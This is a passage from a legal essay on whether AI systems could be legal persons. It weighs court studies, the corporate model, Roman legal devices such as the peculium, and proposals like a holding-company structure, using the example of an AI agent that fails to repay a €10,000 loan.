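Banteka first searched for "legal person" in cases that mentioned corporations or companies. The next search added "artificial entities" and excluded cases about fetuses and abortion, where courts considered different factors. Banteka then narrowed the search to the years before 1947, the date the study gives for a federal statute that defined "person" to include corporations, to see what judges had thought important without that definition. Further searches for "juridical entities" and "juridical persons" eventually covered all years and stopped when they produced no new cases. The final sample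 had 53 cases: 10 from the Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts.

Banteka read the passages in which judges gave their legal grounds and assigned each ground a code. After several rounds of revision there were 32 codes, covering such things as whether the entity could own property, whether it could exist forever and whether it consisted of individuals. The results for some of them were:

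| Condition | Share of the 53 cases |
|---|---|
| A specific statute makes the entity a legal person | 47% |
| The entity can sue and be sued | 40% |
| A statute covers the entity implicitly | 15% |
| The entity resembles a natural person | 6% |
| The entity has autonomy | 2% |

Novelli and colleagues, who used a 2020 draft, give 15% for the ability to sue. The 32 conditions did not include intelligence or awareness, which are prominent in academic writing about AI personhood.

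Banteka concluded that the courts' approach had been inconsistent and did not support legal personhood for AI. In Banteka's view, existing legal grounds prevent courts from granting it and should make legislators hesitate. One reason is that some courts looked for an aggregate of individuals, which an AI system is not. This condition appeared in a quarter of the lower state court cases.

The finding of inconsistency is convincing. In two similar cases, courts at the same level both considered whether the entity could own property and whether it could sue. One also considered contracts and constitutional rights, while the other looked at transactions and perpetual existence, and neither explained its choice. Banteka also points out that much of the reasoning was circular. A company can sue because it is a legal person, so its ability to sue cannot explain why it is one. Banteka's partial explanation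 is that companies were already doing these things when judges had to decide their legal status.

The study is weaker evidence about how courts would treat AI. The searches were designed to find cases about companies and similar bodies, and the parties in such cases seldom had a reason to argue about intelligence or awareness. We cannot infer from their silence what a judge would do if an AI system's lawyers raised the subject. The number of cases that mention a condition also does not measure how much it influenced the result.

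The advice to legislators does not follow from the figures either. Courts most often relied on a statute, which is a good reason for them to wait for one before recognising an AI system. But a legislature has no such reason to wait, because it writes the statutes. It would need to know whether AI personhood would do more good than harm, a question Banteka deliberately left out of the study's method.

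## Whether the corporate model fits an entity without human members

Some of the American courts that Banteka studied looked for a group of individuals behind an artificial person. A Roman town had citizens and a cathedral chapter had canons, but an AI system has no members. Opponents of AI personhood argue that the comparison with corporations fails for this reason.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. Corporations are "aggregations of humans", so a court can trace a corporate decision to somebody. An AI system is manufactured, and even its makers may be unable to explain what it did. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, but holding the car liable would be "an empty formality" if it owned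 nothing.

Chesterman also doubts that software needs legal personhood to do business. Programs already make contracts for their users, and American legislation such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes these contracts valid without treating the program as a person.

Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, makes a similar objection in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons*. He writes that corporations consist at least partly of living human beings, whereas AI consists of the processed residue of what people said and made in the past. But Orts also wants the law to recognise rivers, forests and some old trees as legal persons, with human stewards to act for them. A tree has no human members either, so the lack of members cannot by itself rule out AI. Orts bases his case for trees on the threat to biodiversity, and he does not think cognitive ability alone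 gives software a comparable claim. He would make the producers and users of AI share strict liability (liability without proof of fault), similar to what the common law imposes on keepers of dangerous animals.

### What the members are for

An entity's members protect its creditors less than the objection suggests. Under Ulpian's rule the citizens did not owe the town's debts, and shareholders today do not normally owe a company's. Likewise, after the International Tin Council, through which a group of states had tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, the House of Lords held that its creditors could not recover their losses from the member states.

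The members of a universitas made its decisions, appointed its representative and could be held personally responsible for what they had done. Innocent IV, for example, let judges excommunicate guilty canons. An AI system also has people around it, such as its developer, owner and users. The fear is that making the system a legal person would let them avoid personal responsibility.

*Vital, Sophia, and Co* (Pagallo, 2018) reports critics' concerns that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that robots could violate human rights without anyone being able to hold them to account. Company law has a partial remedy for the first abuse. A court can "pierce the corporate veil", disregarding the company and holding the people behind it liable. Courts rarely do this, and it works only if they can find someone behind the company. They might not find anyone if an AI system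 had acted for years without instructions.

Avila Negri, in *Robot as Legal Person*, objects that supporters of electronic personhood describe the corporate model as if it had worked without problems. Limited liability moves some of a company's risks onto other people, and not all of them can protect themselves. A bank that lends to a mining company can charge more interest or ask for security, but people whose water the mine pollutes have no chance to negotiate. Avila Negri also objects to a single status for all robots, since a surgical robot, a military drone and a companion for an elderly person raise different problems.

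Avila Negri adds that a compensation fund does not need a new legal person to own it. This is a serious problem for the European Parliament's 2017 proposal, which was mainly about paying for damage.

### An AI agent borrows money

Suppose the borrower in the earlier example is an AI agent instead of a town. The agent runs an online shop and has not repaid the €10,000 it borrowed. A statute has made the agent a legal person but contains no other rules about it.

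A lender seeking repayment from an AI agent that runs a shop will first look for assets. A Roman town had a common chest, but the shop's bank account, its stock and the computers that run the agent may all belong to somebody else. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) quotes Hadfield and Koh, who accept that AI agents could be legal persons but say that they would need assets in their own name that a court could seize. Even then, the agent might spend everything before the lender sued. A company can do that too, although directors who deliberately empty a company risk being sued themselves.

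The lender also needs someone to answer the lawsuit. A Roman town's council appointed a representative by vote, but an AI agent has no council. It might be able to write its own defence, or hire a lawyer if it had money. This problem is less serious than the lack of assets. When nobody appeared for a Roman town, the governor could let the creditor take the town's common property, and a modern court could do the same with any property the agent had.

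It is harder to say who authorised the loan. A Roman town owed a loan only if it had benefited from the money; otherwise, the lender had to pursue whoever had arranged it. If the agent spent the €10,000 on stock, the shop's owner benefited. If it bought more computing power for itself, a court would have to decide whether software can benefit from anything. If the loan did not bind the agent, the lender would again have to pursue whoever had arranged it, and the statute would have to specify who that was, perhaps the person who put the agent into service.

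It may also be unclear whether the agent is still the same debtor. Ulpian thought that a universitas survived even if all its members changed, and his rule works quite well for retraining. The debt can stay with the name even if the developer has altered every part of the model since the loan. The rule does not help with copying, because a universitas such as a town could not be copied. If the operator now runs three copies of the agent, each might owe €10,000, each might owe a third of that, or only the original might owe anything.

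Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) point out in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that even one running copy of an AI system may use servers in several cities or countries. Developers also update their models constantly, and it is unclear when an update amounts to learning and when it produces a different individual.

The law could settle who the debtor is by using a public register. The debtor would be a numbered entry and the bank account listed under it, whatever software operated the account. Alexander and colleagues count this as an advantage of the corporate form, since the people drafting the rules can stipulate what belongs to the new entity. The corporate model can make the loan enforceable this way, but the debtor is then the registered fund and not the AI system that manages it. The owner could replace the system with a different model or a human manager, and the fund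 would still owe the debt.

### Legal persons without members

Supporters of AI personhood can reply that foundations are already legal persons without members. Similarly, canon 115 of the Catholic Church's 1983 code divides juridic persons into those made up of persons (*universitates personarum*) and those made up of things (*universitates rerum*).

The same canon says that one or more human beings, or a college, must direct a universitas of things. An ordinary foundation likewise has a founder who chose its purpose and a board that carries it out, and the Whanganui River has guardians. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in the river's case is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself. These examples show that a legal person can exist without members, but all of them have human managers.

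Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law might already permit something closer to an independent AI. According to Brensing's summary of his argument, the rules for forming a limited liability company do not expressly require human agency, so an autonomous system could in theory set one up. If a person founded such a company, put software in charge and then left, the only people still involved might be its customers and whoever supplied its computing power. Lynn LoPucki replied in 2017 that such "algorithmic entities" would help people evade responsibility and carry on illegal business, and wanted the law to require adequate human oversight. Brensing thinks later rules on disclosing who really owns a company have met some of these concerns, but reports that no country has legislated specifically on companies formed by algorithms.

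Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes keeping a human in the structure permanently. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and make contracts. A holding company, controlled by a natural person, would own and direct the operating company. It could veto the operating company's decisions or shut the system down. Auditors would check the operating company every year. Half its net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. Brensing is developing a pilot with a limited company in Cyprus.

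This structure resolves every question that the unpaid loan raised. The operating company owes the €10,000 and pays from its own assets. The holding company represents it, and replacing the AI model does not affect the debt. But all of this follows from ordinary company law. Brensing calls the arrangement limited legal personhood for AI, yet also says that the legal agency belongs to the company, not the AI system.

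Brensing's promise of "ultimate human liability" is also limited, because the owner of a limited company does not normally owe its debts, and the person who controls the holding company is one step further away. Brensing relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil and hold that person liable when someone has used the structure to evade legal obligations. If the operating company had honestly lost the money and had only €4,000 left, the lender would probably lose €6,000 unless the holding company had guaranteed the loan.

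### Personhood on the human model

Alexander and colleagues think the corporate form would be wrong for some future AI systems that people may want to marry, set free or name in their wills. They would continue to treat the systems of 2025 as objects. They argue that the law would become inconsistent if many people treated a robot as a companion while every court had to treat it as property. Their objection is not based on these systems' lack of members, and it does not require them to be conscious.

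Giving a robot a company would not make the robot a legal person. Alexander and colleagues compare the company to a grandfather's art supply business, which is not the same thing as the grandfather. He can at least run the business, because he is already a person in law. A robot with a company named after it would still be property and would have no legal control over the company. A court can also dissolve a company or disregard it for reasons of policy, and a right not to be enslaved would offer little protection if a court could withdraw it in the same way. Companies also lack some of the rights that matter most to human beings, such as liberty.

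For a restricted class of advanced systems, Alexander and colleagues therefore favour the kind of personhood that humans have, which the law recognises rather than creates. A state could register such a system and issue an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. They do not say which systems would qualify. They compare the difficulty of deciding this to that faced by the drafters of the 1951 refugee convention, who disagreed deeply about what a refugee was but still produced a workable definition.

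The comparison with the grandfather's business is convincing, and the unpaid loan supports the same conclusion, since the debtor turned out to be a registered fund. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Alexander and colleagues find it hard to imagine a workaround for someone who wants to leave money to a robot, but people already leave money in trust for the care of their pets, which are property. They also accept that governments might limit an AI system's basic rights to protect humanity, which reduces the advantage of rights that nobody can withdraw. A state that registers an AI system as an individual also has to decide what happens when someone copies it, a question that incorporation lets a legislature avoid.

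### A fund without a person

Other scholars would keep treating AI systems as property and borrow a different Roman device, the *peculium*, a fund that a master owned but his slave traded with.

Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that Roman law at first let masters profit from their slaves' contracts without being liable for them. Traders were reluctant to deal with slaves on these terms. The praetors gradually introduced six legal actions that a trader could bring against the master, and the action on the peculium was only one of them.

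Suppose that a slave runs a bakery with a peculium of 9,000 sesterces, all of it in trading stock. He owes 8,000 to a grain dealer and 4,000 to his own master. How much the dealer can recover depends on what the master did:

- If the master only granted the fund, the dealer can sue him up to its value. The master deducts the 4,000 that the slave owes him first, so the dealer gets 5,000.
- If the master knew that the slave was trading with the stock, he loses this priority. The 9,000 covers three-quarters of the total debt of 12,000, so the dealer gets 6,000 and the master gets 3,000.
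- If the master put the slave in charge of the bakery, or ordered him to buy the grain, he owes the dealer the full 8,000.
- If the grain went to feed the master's household, the dealer can sue him for the benefit he received, even if the fund is empty.

The sixth action covered slaves who captained ships, and made the master fully liable for business within the captain's authority.

Pagallo argues that a modern peculium could make AI agents accountable in business without making them legal persons. The owner would set aside a fund to cover the agent's contracts. Registers and insurance could serve the same purpose. Pagallo says many writers confuse the ability to act in business with legal personhood, and notes that the European Union existed for almost two decades without being a legal person. He rejects full legal personhood for AI for the foreseeable future.

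If the owner of the online shop had given its agent a fund of €6,000, the lender could recover up to that amount from the owner. The owner would appear in court, and copying the agent would not change who owed the money. But under the full set of Roman rules, an owner who had put the agent in charge of the shop would owe the whole €10,000 if borrowing was part of the job. A modern law that adopted only the limit on liability would treat the owners of AI agents more generously than Roman law treated masters. Heine and Quintavalla make a related criticism of scholars who concentrate on the peculium and neglect the other actions. They think Roman law shows the value of different rules for different kinds of authority, though they do not offer it as a blueprint for AI.

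The peculium also gives little protection to people who never made a contract. When a slave injured someone, the master generally had to pay for the harm or hand over the slave, but handing over a copy of a computer program would not compensate anyone.

The obvious objection is that the peculium was part of slavery. Chesterman thinks that long-discarded slave law is a poor basis for a reform that legislatures could enact without it. In *Back to (for) the Future*, Deibel (2021) compares Roman slaves with AI at length because Roman law treated slaves as both persons and things, but says the comparison is not a defence of slavery. Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge that slaves, unlike AI systems, were human beings who could think and feel.

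A Roman slave had reasons to manage his peculium, the fund his master let him use, carefully, because he could hope to be freed and had to fear punishment. Nobody can assume that an AI agent would respond to either. The comparison also makes light of what Roman masters did to people if AI systems have no feelings or interests. If some future system did have them, its resemblance to a slave with a peculium would be a reason to reject the arrangement. A legislature that only wants owners to set aside money for their software's debts can require this without relying on the comparison to slavery.
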